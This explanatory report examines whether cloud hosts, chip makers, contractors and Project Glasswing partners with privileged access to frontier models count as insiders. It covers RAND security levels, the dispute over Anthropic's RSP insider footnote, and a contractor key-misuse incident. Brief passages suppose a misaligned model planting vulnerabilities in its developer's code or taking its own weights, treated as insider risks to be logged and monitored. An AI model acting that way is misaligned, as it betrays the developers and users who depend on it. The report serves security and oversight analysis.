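# Whether third parties given privileged access to frontier AI models count as insiders

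## What insiders, internal models and privileged access are

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI models at a given time. The companies that train them, called developers, offer most of them to the public. Developers also give outside organisations, such as cloud hosts, chip makers, security firms, contractors and evaluators, access on special terms to some models or to the machines that hold them. This is privileged access, meaning access that ordinary customers lack. Developers mostly write one set of rules for their own staff and another for customers, and it is often unclear which set applies to an organisation with privileged access.

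Suppose a developer gives engineers at a chip company access to a non-public model to write faster software for the chips the model runs on. Do the developer's rules for its own staff apply to those engineers, or its rules for customers, or neither? The example is hypothetical, but some chip companies do work closely with developers. AMD (2026) describes its partnership with OpenAI as "full-stack co-design" and says their on-stage discussion covered AI-assisted programming of graphics processors.

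### Weights, interfaces and internal deployment

A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer, who cannot monitor the copy or switch it off. In its report on securing model weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) explains that weights are worth stealing because training a frontier model takes vast amounts of computing power and data, and a good deal of know-how. Running a finished model takes only some computing power and knowledge of its architecture, which a thief might infer from the weights. RAND cited an estimate that training GPT-4 cost $78 million, while processing a thousand tokens (about 750 words) cost less than half a cent. Prices have changed since, but these figures illustrate the gap.

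Most users reach a model only through an interface, without access to its weights. They send text to the developer's servers and get text back. The developer can log requests, block some of them and close accounts. This is much safer than handing over the weights, but it doesn't fully prevent copying. Someone who collects enough answers can train an imitation on them, a technique called distillation. Researchers have also recovered one component of OpenAI models' weights through ordinary interface access, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

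An unreleased model is one that the developer, and perhaps a few chosen recipients, can use but the public cannot. Delaney and Acharya (2025) write in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spent months in this state. Developers delay release partly for safety testing and partly for commercial reasons, since selling a model that speeds up their own research would also speed up their competitors' research. Delaney and Acharya also suggest deliberately giving unreleased models to outside security firms, so that the firms can use them to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers get hold of the models.

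Internal deployment is, roughly, the use of a model within the organisation that developed it, but definitions differ on whether outsiders can also have access. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, trace the usual definition through several earlier papers. Under that definition, a system is internally deployed when it is available "exclusively for the developing organization". Read strictly, this means the model would stop being internally deployed when the chip engineers first logged in. Charnock and colleagues prefer a wider definition, under which a model is internally deployed if the developer uses it inside the company for privileged tasks, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if people elsewhere can use it too. They argue that otherwise a model doing safety-critical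 work inside the company would be overlooked merely because it is also available outside.

Their definition would cover the chip company's model. It is less helpful for deciding whether the engineers count as insiders. Writing software that makes a frontier model run faster looks like a privileged task, but the engineers work for another company, on its premises.

### What recipients can get

The greatest access a developer can give a third party is custody of the machines that hold the model's weights. A cloud company has custody when a model runs in its data centres, and an organisation that runs the model independently on its own premises has even more control. Custody creates a risk of theft and sabotage. RAND warns that physical access to a machine usually leads to meaningful access to its data, and that encryption alone will not stop a capable attacker who can install a device and wait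 for someone to type the password. The experts RAND consulted had high hopes for confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data even while a program is using it, but the versions available for AI chips in 2024 did not protect against physical attacks.

A version with fewer safeguards gives less control over the model but more freedom in using it. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but some also keep "helpful-only" versions that comply with nearly anything. Testers want these because a refusal reveals little about what the model could do for a malicious user. However, a recipient could misuse such a version, for example to get a working cyberattack. Developers restrict even their own staff's access. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, two companies said they give staff access only for a limited time and for a legitimate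 research need. An outside evaluator with a helpful-only model may therefore have access that many of the developer's employees lack.

The chip engineers can use an unreleased model through an interface, with its normal safeguards on. They can use it months before their competitors can, which gives them a commercial advantage, intended or not. They can also lose control of their credentials. Delaney and Acharya report that in July 2025 a staff member of the Department of Government Efficiency, a US government body, accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models of the developer xAI.

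Sometimes people reach the model through a contractor's systems, so the developer deals with the contractor's account and may not know who is using it. RAND illustrates the risk with examples from outside AI. Attackers stole a credential from a subcontractor of the US Office of Personnel Management and reached tens of millions of security-clearance records. In 2022 a hacking group broke into a vendor of Okta, a company that manages logins for other businesses, and gained access to 366 companies through Okta.

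At the lowest level of access, a recipient cannot query the model and gets only its outputs, such as a piece of code or a list of flaws in the recipient's own software. The recipient can still benefit from work that its competitors cannot commission, and a large enough collection of outputs can be used for distillation. Charnock and colleagues warn that a compromised or misaligned model could plant exploitable vulnerabilities in its developer's code. A company that installs code from the same model takes a similar risk.

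Leaks of know-how do not follow this ranking. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write about "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that make models better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. An insight may fit into one conversation, whereas weights are a huge file on guarded servers. Stolen weights give the thief one working model, but a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, if the thief has the computing power and staff to apply it. An engineer who tunes chips for an unreleased model might well learn how its designers built it, and could leak knowledge that a technician guarding the servers would never see.

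### Two meanings of "insider"

In everyday speech, an insider is a member of an organisation, usually an employee. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines the term more broadly. In its *Defining Insider Threats*, an insider is anyone who has or once had "authorized access to or knowledge of" an organisation's resources, such as its information, equipment, networks and systems. CISA's examples include contractors, vendors, custodians and repair staff. It classes "third-party threats", which involve contractors and vendors who are not formal members of the organisation, as a kind of insider threat. CISA revised its insider threat guide in September 2026, but the changes that Infosecurity Magazine reported cover topics such as remote work, visitor screening and the use of AI to deceive, not the definition.

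Other US government bodies define insiders differently. The National Insider Threat Task Force, which CISA also quotes, counts anyone with authorised access, but not people who only have knowledge. The US Department of Commerce defines an insider as a person "within a group or organization" who has access, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of the word. The chip engineers are insiders under the task force's definition but arguably not under the department's.

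The word matters in AI security partly because of RAND's five security levels, which companies and researchers use as a yardstick. Each level describes the attackers that a system can probably withstand. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions:

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Upper limit of the attackers' resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
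| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money but far more access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

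RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. The important step for insiders is from SL2 to SL3, because SL2 doesn't cover them. RAND still calls them one of the biggest risks at SL2.

RAND uses "insider" in close to its everyday sense. It gives company employees as its example and puts vendors with access to information in a different category, supply chain attacks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep this division and list cloud providers and contractors among the vendors. So a developer that reaches SL3 has defended itself against its own disgruntled staff, while other SL3 requirements cover a cloud company's technicians. Under those requirements, no third-party service has access to the weights. At SL4, the developer must have a clear policy that third parties never get access.

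But RAND also allows a developer at SL3 to store its weights with a cloud provider, on machines that no other customer shares. Both rules can hold only if a host can store the weights without having "access" to them, which depends on the technical details of each data centre. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not provide the isolation that SL4 demands.

### Four tests and one engineer

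These usages reflect different ideas of what makes someone an insider. Maya, a hypothetical engineer, works for the chip company, has signed a confidentiality agreement with the developer, and uses the developer's unreleased model through an interface to make it run faster on her employer's chips.

Under the employment test, only people who work for the developer are insiders, so Maya is not one. The test is easy to apply because a payroll list settles most cases, but it doesn't measure the danger a person poses. It includes a summer intern with no access to anything sensitive and excludes a technician who has keys to the server room but is paid by a cloud company.

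The access test counts anyone with authorised access to the protected asset as an insider, so a person can be an insider for one asset and not for another. Maya is an insider with respect to the unreleased model but not its weights, which she cannot see through the interface. A technician at the data centre may be an insider with respect to the weights but not the model, because he can touch the machines but has no account on the model. The test also needs some limit, because every paying customer has limited authorised access to a developer's systems, and a definition that counted them all as insiders would be useless.

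Under the purpose test, sharing stays internal if it serves to develop or evaluate the model. One person's use can therefore be internal for one task and not for another. Maya's work on making the model run faster plausibly counts as development, but using the same model to fix software for another of her employer's customers does not. The developer would have to know the purpose of each request, which is hard to determine from logs.

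The duty test treats anyone who has accepted a duty of confidence as an insider. Maya qualifies because she signed a contract accepting that duty, but a colleague who borrows her login without having signed does not. If Maya's employer had signed instead of her, her status would depend on whether the contract binds individual staff.

The tests give different results again when Maya changes jobs. She still isn't the developer's employee, and she no longer uses the model. Her duty of confidence continues if the agreement provides for it. She remains an insider under CISA's definition because she once had access and still has the knowledge.

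### What follows from the label

Being considered an insider could be a nuisance for Maya. At SL3, RAND expects background checks on all employees, extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights or sensitive systems, and clear notice that the company monitors what they do with the weights. A developer that regarded her as an insider would have reason to want similar measures, but it doesn't employ her, so it would need the chip company's cooperation. US defence rules make the outside firm responsible. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *Industrial Security Letter* (2026) restates that contractors with security clearances must run their own insider threat programmes.

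Calling someone an insider can also remove protection. Because insiders are hard to stop, a developer might promise to keep its weights safe from outside thieves but make an exception for insiders. The promise then doesn't cover theft by anyone the developer calls an insider. If that includes the staff of a large cloud company, the promise covers much less, even though nothing has changed at the data centre. The dispute over Anthropic's wording for companies that hold its weights is about an exception of this sort.

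Release rules raise the same problem. A law might require a developer to publish a safety report before making a model available to outsiders. If the chip company counts as an insider, the model hasn't been released and the developer doesn't owe a report yet, even if many of Maya's colleagues use the model every day. (Existing laws in California, New York and the European Union each define this boundary in their own terms.) A developer that could choose its definition case by case could call Maya an insider when a release rule is at stake and an outsider when the question is who pays for her background check.

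## Cloud and chip companies that hold Anthropic's model weights

Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Anthropic's Claude models to their cloud customers. They run Claude in their own data centres, so their machines hold copies of its weights. All three also compete with Anthropic in AI, and Amazon and Google design AI chips. In late 2025 a public argument began over whether people who work for these companies count as insiders. Anthropic had promised to protect its weights from most thieves, with an exception for some insiders, but had never defined "insider".

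### The promise and its exceptions

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks first published in 2023. The version at issue, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), requires a stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for models with certain abilities, such as being able to significantly help people with basic technical training build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. ASL-3 has a deployment standard, which deals with misuse by the model's users, and a security standard, which deals with theft of the weights. To meet the security standard, Anthropic must be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". If it can't show this, it must find interim measures that give the same assurance or restrict the model.

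In the policy, "most attackers" covers politically motivated hackers, criminal hacker groups, organised cybercrime, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and "internal employees". It also covers state programmes that use broad techniques not aimed at Anthropic in particular. It excludes states that do target Anthropic, for instance by compromising an insider, and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources and the skill to develop new kinds of attack.

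The phrase "internal employees" has a footnote, number 11, and most of the dispute is about that footnote. In it, Anthropic commits itself to "robust controls to mitigate basic insider risk" but puts "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders" out of scope. A basic insider has neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has persistent access to such systems or can request time-limited access. So "sophisticated" has nothing to do with skill here. A gifted hacker in the marketing department who can't reach those systems is a basic insider, while a careless engineer with standing access is a sophisticated one. (Someone who could request access but hasn't yet done so seems to fit both definitions.)

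Neither definition makes clear who counts as an insider. Other passages suggest that Anthropic meant its own staff, though none of them defines the term. The footnote is attached to the word "employees". An early passage, about deployment rather than theft, describes internal users as "our employees". An appendix on the older ASL-2 standard puts vendors' security under "supply chain" and the insider risk programme under "workforce".

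Before May 2025, Anthropic's policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 widened the exception to all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state was behind them, which Anthropic (2026) describes in its public log of updates as "a minor revision". Anthropic explains in the policy's change log that the weapons threat involves large numbers of people getting hold of an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a trick that reliably gets a model to ignore its safeguards) than through theft. It adds that "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft" doesn't change the risk much. This reasoning fits Anthropic's staff better than it fits people at three of the largest companies in the world, who are not Anthropic's employees and may be numerous.

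A separate clause, on what the policy calls third-party environments, requires Anthropic to document how its models will meet the security criteria even when they run in a partner's environment "that may have a different set of safeguards". The same standard, including its exception for insiders, therefore applies in the partner's data centre, but the clause doesn't settle whether a technician who works there is an outside attacker or an insider.

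When policy wording like this is "unintentionally ambiguous", Anthropic follows the judgment of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, and aims to clarify the wording in the next update.

### Habryka's argument

Oliver Habryka (2025) argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Anthropic had probably broken its promise. Habryka runs LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. He had sent Anthropic roughly the same argument a month or two earlier.

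His premise was that weights are no more secure than the companies that host them. Claude was available in many regions of Amazon's and Google's clouds, and on the day he published, Microsoft announced that it would offer Claude too. He inferred that the weights were in many ordinary data centres, without the extra precautions of the high-security clouds that governments use. He also thought it unlikely that Anthropic had cameras in those buildings, or entry records that the host couldn't alter.

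Habryka also pointed out that Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams and made no exception for teams at the companies that host its weights. If a senior executive at one of the three hosts ordered such a team to steal Claude, the team would have almost unlimited physical access to some of the machines. Habryka believed that a competent team could then extract the weights fairly easily, though at great risk to the company's business and reputation. In support, he cited Anthropic's own paper on what data centres would need to make such theft nearly impossible, and wrote that most of those measures were not yet standard practice.

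Anthropic might avoid this conclusion through one of the policy's exceptions. Habryka didn't think the exception for about ten very capable groups applied, because a host's own team wouldn't need state backing or a new kind of attack. He also thought that if Amazon and Google were capable enough to qualify, many more than ten organisations would be. The other option is to count the hosts' staff as insiders. Habryka thought this would be "a big stretch", since everyone he had asked took the word to mean people who work at Anthropic.

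Both readings are a problem for Anthropic. If the hosts' staff are outsiders, the promise covers theft by them, and Anthropic needs defences against people whose employer owns the data centre. If they are insiders, Anthropic may have kept its promise, but the promise excludes some of the people best placed to steal the weights, and readers weren't told this.

Is such a theft at all likely? Habryka guessed that there was a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of it, and about a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He compared it to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which was a huge scandal but did happen. A critic on Twitter put the chance near zero, since the theft would be a felony and would do permanent damage to a company that was robbing its own customer. Habryka's reply was that Anthropic had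 promised to withstand certain classes of attackers, whatever their motives. He also found it odd to promise protection against corporate spies and then leave out the ones with the most to gain. (What, he asked, would Toyota do with Claude's weights?)

That reply is a good answer to whether Anthropic kept its word, but a weaker one to whether anyone should worry. Habryka wanted to know whether the policy meant anything, because if it didn't, people should put their effort into forms of governance that don't depend on companies holding themselves to their own rules. He didn't claim that Anthropic had been especially reckless. His case is weakest on the facts, because he hadn't inspected any data centre and inferred their security from public availability lists, Anthropic's paper and his general knowledge of the field. He was even less sure of a postscript suggesting that Microsoft's data centres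 were less secure than the other two companies' and might be open to a wider range of attackers. Nvidia, the chip maker, was also a party to the Microsoft deal, but the argument doesn't depend on its staff, since a company can supply chips without holding a copy of the weights.

### The replies from Anthropic

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under the post: "We do extend ASL-3 protections to all of our deployment environments." He said this included cloud environments and that Anthropic had made no exceptions for the hosts Habryka named. He agreed that an exception would have been a violation, but said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships.

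This apparent denial leaves open whether a host could steal the weights, because a data centre could have every ASL-3 protection and still be open to theft by its owner if the standard doesn't cover such theft. Habryka therefore asked whether Anthropic was confident that none of its hosts could extract the weights, even with a senior executive's approval. If so, he wrote, Anthropic was in compliance. Clinton replied briefly by email, partly off the record. According to Habryka, Clinton said that the May 2025 update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, dealt with the concern. That answer makes sense only if at least some people at the hosts count as insiders.

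Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said so more openly, writing that Habryka's scenario was "out of scope for our RSP" and citing the same update. He also doubted the scenario, because he didn't think these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, or that their executives would approve such a theft, at least until AI was far more capable.

Habryka objected that this reading leads to absurd results. Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to a rival company's chief executive on his promise not to use them, and if he broke that promise, Anthropic would still be within its policy because he would now be an insider. The example is extreme, but using the access test to define an exception does create a problem. A developer makes people insiders by giving them access, so each new host it signs up reduces the number of potential thieves it has promised to stop.

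In reply, Karnofsky appealed to ordinary usage in the security field. He had searched for "insider risk" and found CISA's definition, which includes vendors. He also said the category seemed natural to him for two reasons. First, people with authorised access are hard to defend against in similar ways, whoever employs them. Second, extra protection against them brings limited benefits, because a company already has its own incentives to keep the group small and vetted. The second reason is weaker for hosts than for staff, since Amazon hires and vets its own technicians and Anthropic can only ask how it does so.

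Another commenter pointed out that RAND's report mostly uses "insider" for employees. Version 2.2 doesn't help choose between the two usages, because its list of existing guidance includes both RAND's report and a document that CISA helped write.

Habryka also said he had talked to between five and fifteen people, many with some background in cybersecurity, and that none outside Anthropic shared Karnofsky's reading. He had also asked Claude and Google's Gemini, and their answers matched his reading. These responses suggest that a careful reader in 2025 would probably have taken "insiders" to mean Anthropic's staff. The evidence isn't strong, because Habryka chose whom to ask and Gemini's answer referred to a specific definition of insiders that isn't in the policy. Habryka was 75% confident that a neutral judge would agree with him. Karnofsky remained unconvinced that his own reading was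 the unusual one, though he wasn't confident either, and he said he would push for clearer wording in the next version.

Habryka estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 people met Karnofsky's definition of a sophisticated insider and so fell under the exception, while the people he had consulted expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky answered that most of the people who met the definition worked at Anthropic, and that he didn't believe thousands of people at its partners had authorised access to the weights.

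Habryka was counting people with access to systems that process weights, which is the footnote's wording, while Karnofsky was counting people with authorised access to the weights themselves. Karnofsky admitted that he had asked around and still didn't know why the footnote was worded that way. Taken literally, the wording is too broad for either side, because Maya, the hypothetical engineer at a chip company, sends prompts to a system that processes weights, and so does every paying customer. Its drafters must have intended something narrower, and Karnofsky's reading is a reasonable guess.

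### Physical access without authorisation

Later in the exchange, Karnofsky conceded that he thought of the attackers in scope as including people at partner organisations who can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but he said that the judgment wasn't his to make and that he didn't know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls.

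The table applies the three readings of "insider" to people who might steal the weights. "Yes" means that Anthropic promised protection against that person.

| Possible thief | Insiders are Anthropic's staff | Insiders are all who can reach the systems | Insiders are all with authorised access to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic engineer with access to the weights | No | No | No |
| Anthropic recruiter without access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
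| Host's technician who services the machines | Yes | No | Yes |
| Host's engineer with authorised access to the weights | Yes | No | No |
| Host's executive who orders a theft | Yes | Probably not | Depends on who counts as authorised |

Under Karnofsky's reading, in the last column, the promise covers the technician, and most of the people at a host who could get near the weights are probably in the technician's position. This is a large retreat from the claim that Habryka's whole scenario was out of scope, because an espionage team with physical access but no authorisation would be in scope even if it worked for Amazon.

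The executive is the difficult case because it isn't clear who authorises access. Anthropic might approve named people at the host for a particular task. Or the host might decide which of its own staff need access to keep the service running, in which case an executive who wants to steal the weights could authorise the thieves. Habryka was surprised to learn that anyone at the hosts had authorised access. He wondered whether the heads of Microsoft and Google DeepMind were now sophisticated insiders, free to download Claude and study its design. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic could still treat a theft as a security incident even if it was out of scope for ASL-3. Habryka accepted this and suggested separating permission to access weights from permission to move them to new machines or work on them without extensive logging. But he estimated that the exception still covered hundreds of people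 with the opportunity and motive to steal the weights, or perhaps only tens if few people at the hosts had authorised access.

Permission to handle the weights on certain machines needn't include permission to copy them elsewhere. A policy could treat the host's engineer as an insider when he handles the weights on those machines and as an ordinary thief if he copies them elsewhere without permission. Footnote 11 makes no such distinction, so if a person has the right to do one thing with the weights, the promise doesn't cover anything else he might do with them.

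Another commenter pointed out that criminals often break in by hacking an insider and using that person's access. If the exception covers a large share of Anthropic's technical employees, it is hard to see how the company could be highly protected against organised cybercrime, which the policy places in scope. Adding people at the hosts would give criminals more accounts to try.

Karnofsky's position makes more sense if one sets aside the word "insider" and considers the danger he had in mind. At the capability level of the time, he was mainly worried about terrorists acting alone or in small groups. A technician who steals weights might sell them to anyone, whereas Google or Microsoft would presumably keep a stolen model to itself. On that view, it is sensible to defend against the technician and worry less about the executive. Habryka called it "a fine call" not to defend against theft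 by major US competitors, as long as the policy made that clear, which it didn't. Version 2.2 lists corporate espionage teams as attackers, even though they don't usually pass what they steal to terrorists.

Habryka would have preferred the policy to make an explicit exception for major computing providers. Failing that, he wanted it to replace the word "insider", or at least define it. Any of these changes would have had more force than Karnofsky's clarification. Karnofsky was commenting on a forum and said that the judgment wasn't his. The policy gave the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the power to settle ambiguities.

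### Whether hardware can keep the host out

If the promise covers technicians, Anthropic has to be able to stop them, which requires the host's help. One commenter told Habryka that cloud companies had largely solved this problem, and that being near a server is not the same as being able to read what is on it. The commenter's example was Nitro, the system on which Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs its customers' workloads. By this account, Nitro gives no AWS employee, however senior, any way to reach customers' data. It has no master account, even for maintenance, and the restrictions are built into the hardware, so they don't depend on staff obeying rules. NCC Group, a security firm, reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine AWS's claims and no indication that an AWS employee could reach customers' data.

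Habryka replied that people with unlimited physical access to hardware have a long record of defeating its protections, and that data centres couldn't yet withstand such attacks. He argued that Anthropic would otherwise have had little reason to publish a paper on what data centres still needed.

Both sides could be right, because they were considering different thieves. The commenter described systems that stop individual operators from getting around the controls, while Habryka described a team with an executive's backing that could count on its employer's cooperation. NCC Group's review is good evidence that a lone technician at AWS would fail to steal the weights. It is much weaker evidence that AWS itself would fail if it wanted them, since AWS builds and maintains the protections. The commenter also treated AWS as representative of any competently run cloud company, but a review of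 AWS's design can't show that Google's or Microsoft's is as good.

Confidential computing could reduce the need to trust the host. The weights stay encrypted until they reach a protected area inside the chip, and the developer releases the key only after the machine proves cryptographically that it is running approved software. The versions available for AI chips in 2024 did not withstand physical attacks. Even one that did would shift some of the trust from the cloud company to the chip maker, because the proof depends on the chip maker's designs and internal keys. An engineer at the chip maker could then matter more to the security of the weights than a technician in the data centre, even without ever having permission to access them. Google and Amazon are both host and chip maker when a developer runs its model on their chips in their clouds.

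Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Habryka accepted that Anthropic can't publish the details of its defences without helping attackers, but he remained sceptical "given just your word". Version 2.2 required plans for independent tests of the security programme, with the findings going to Anthropic's management. It also provided for an outside review about once a year, but the review would cover only whether Anthropic had followed the policy's main procedures, not whether the protections worked.

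### What replaced the footnote

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and has amended it several times since. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, was still current when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains neither footnote 11 nor the clause on third-party environments. The exclusion of sophisticated insiders now appears only in the change log. Anthropic still plans to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, but the policy no longer lists the attackers they are supposed to stop. Anthropic explains in an appendix that specific lists of controls for future models proved too rigid. It now prefers to describe what a developer should be able to argue about the risk from its systems, and which kinds of actors the argument should address.

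Anthropic removed the ambiguous passage instead of clarifying it. This fits Karnofsky's remark during the dispute that the policy's level of detail had probably been a mistake. Nobody can now accuse Anthropic of breaching footnote 11. But it is harder to tell whether Anthropic promises to stop a technician at Amazon than it was in 2025, when the policy included some commitments about corporate spies and partners' environments.

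The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own. The word "insider" appears in both parts, in the provisions for AI that could automate AI research or speed it up dramatically.

Anthropic plans to log all critical activities in its AI development and use AI to search the logs for, among other things, "concerning behavior by insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)". An AI system isn't an employee and can't sign a confidentiality agreement, so it wouldn't be an insider under either the employment test or the duty test. But it does have access, often a great deal of it. If access makes Claude an insider at Anthropic, it is odd to exclude a person at Google with the same access because Google pays him. However, the plan covers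 logs of Anthropic's internal development, which may never include work on a server in someone else's data centre.

The recommendations for the industry go further, in that a developer should be able to argue that "even malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" won't gain much ability to cause a catastrophe. That will probably require controls on "employees and contractors", up to and including the chief executive. In 2025 the policy left out insiders with access to the weights because they were hard to stop and, in Anthropic's view, added little risk. For more capable models, they are among the people a developer should worry about most. "Other insiders" extends the term beyond employees, though it isn't clear how far. "Contractors" might mean people such as a freelance programmer in Anthropic's office, or it might also include the staff of a cloud company with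 a hosting contract.

Anthropic's own employees are also no longer guaranteed access to the unredacted Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models. Before version 3.4, all regular-clearance staff received them. Now Anthropic only has to share them with at least 200 employees, and the rest get a version with minimal redactions. An outside reviewer may see sections in full that most of the staff can't.

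Anthropic thinks the industry will probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for the most capable models. RAND rules out any third-party access to the weights at that level, so a developer that followed the recommendation closely might have to stop using ordinary cloud data centres for its best models.

One qualification could matter a great deal for Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Anthropic recommends basing security requirements on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by "a credible industry-wide safety regime". Companies under such a regime needn't treat one another as "threats to each other's model weights". This resembles the explicit exception for computing providers that Habryka had asked for, but it depends on what rules a company follows, not on whether it provides computing. The reasoning seems to be that a stolen model does less harm in the hands of a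 company that must apply strong safeguards to it, though the theft could still be a disaster for Anthropic's shareholders.

The idea is sensible if the thief is the company, but it works much less well if the thief is an employee. A safety regime might bind Google, but a Google technician who steals weights to sell them is breaking Google's rules as well as Anthropic's, and the buyer may not follow any rules. So such a regime could justify dropping the defences against an espionage team backed by executives, but not those against individual staff. Karnofsky had drawn roughly the same line when he kept unauthorised technicians in scope.

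### What the Risk Reports cover

Since the rewrite, Anthropic's actual protections are described in its Risk Reports. The February 2026 report has one appendix on model weight security, with an overview and a set of notable controls, and another on ASL-2 and ASL-3 protection levels. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also includes weight security among the measures for blocking harmful actions by Anthropic's own models. This follows from counting AI systems as insiders, since a model working inside the company might take the weights. Details about the companies hosting the weights may not become public, because Version 3.4 gives "organizations with whom we work" as an example of the sensitive information that Anthropic may redact.

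The August report does describe a failure involving other outside companies. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models and used the models outside their assigned work. One of the models was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public. The route stayed open for several weeks, but nobody took any weights. Anthropic learned of the route from an outside tip in April 2026, contained it within 90 minutes and closed it the same day.

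These contractors had permission to be on the platform but not to use those models. They were insiders of Anthropic by CISA's definition, but insiders only of the vendors by the employment test. The distinction Karnofsky drew for weights fits them better than either label because it depends on what each person had permission to use. Anthropic could also have used it to determine which use of the key to look for, regardless of who paid the contractors.

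## Claude Mythos Preview and the companies admitted to it

When those contractors misused the key, Anthropic was sharing Claude Mythos Preview only with about 50 organisations. The organisations had joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing security flaws in important software. They used the model by sending it prompts, so most of them never held its weights. Their case raises the questions of which rules apply to a company that may use a model the public can't, and who picks the companies. Neither question came up in the argument over cloud hosts.

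### Who got access

Anthropic announced the model and the programme together on 7 April 2026, and explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026) why it was withholding the model. Mythos Preview could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than nearly any human expert. Within a few weeks it had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's own developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years, and let an attacker crash any machine that ran it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had hit five million times without catching the flaw. The model found nearly all of these flaws, and many ways to exploit them, without human guidance.

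Criminals and hostile states could use the same skills. Anthropic expected comparable models to spread before long, so it wanted the makers of important software to find the flaws in their software first. It didn't plan to offer Mythos Preview to the public, but it hoped to release similarly capable models once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs.

Anthropic had eleven launch partners. Three were the cloud hosts, Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, and two were the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom. The others were Apple, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic didn't name them in the announcement. One recipient was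 the US National Security Agency, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*.

Anthropic promised the participants up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million each if divided equally. It also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. After the preview period, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. They could use the model through Anthropic's interface or the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

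Those three companies therefore had two roles. Their data centres presumably held copies of the weights so that other participants could use the model, and their own security teams could send it prompts, as other partners' teams could. An Amazon data centre technician and an Amazon security engineer would have had different kinds of access to the model, and neither would have needed the other's access to do their job.

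On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many in industries such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a successful attack on the code of any of them could be catastrophic, and that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access. Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Scales Global Cybersecurity Push With Project Glasswing Expansion* also names the chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix, and Okta, the login company that hackers breached through a vendor in 2022.

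### What recipients had to accept

The contract that Glasswing partners signed does not appear to be public. Announcements and press reports reveal some of its terms.

Partners could use the model to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic expected this to include penetration testing, which uses simulated attacks to test a system's defenses. An online summary of the model's system card (a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks), also titled *Project Glasswing*, describes access as restricted to cybersecurity. Under that restriction, Maya, the hypothetical chip engineer, couldn't have used Mythos Preview to make AI models run faster, even if her employer had been a partner.

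The organisations that joined in June had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before they got access. Anthropic didn't list those requirements in its announcement, or say whether the first 50 had met the same ones. The logging terms that applied in April aren't public either. According to Anthropic's current product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, customers of Mythos models must let the company keep their data for 30 days by default so it can monitor for misuse.

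Anthropic also did not publish any limit on how many of a partner's staff could use the model. David Lindner, chief information security officer of the software security company Contrast Security, thought thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*.

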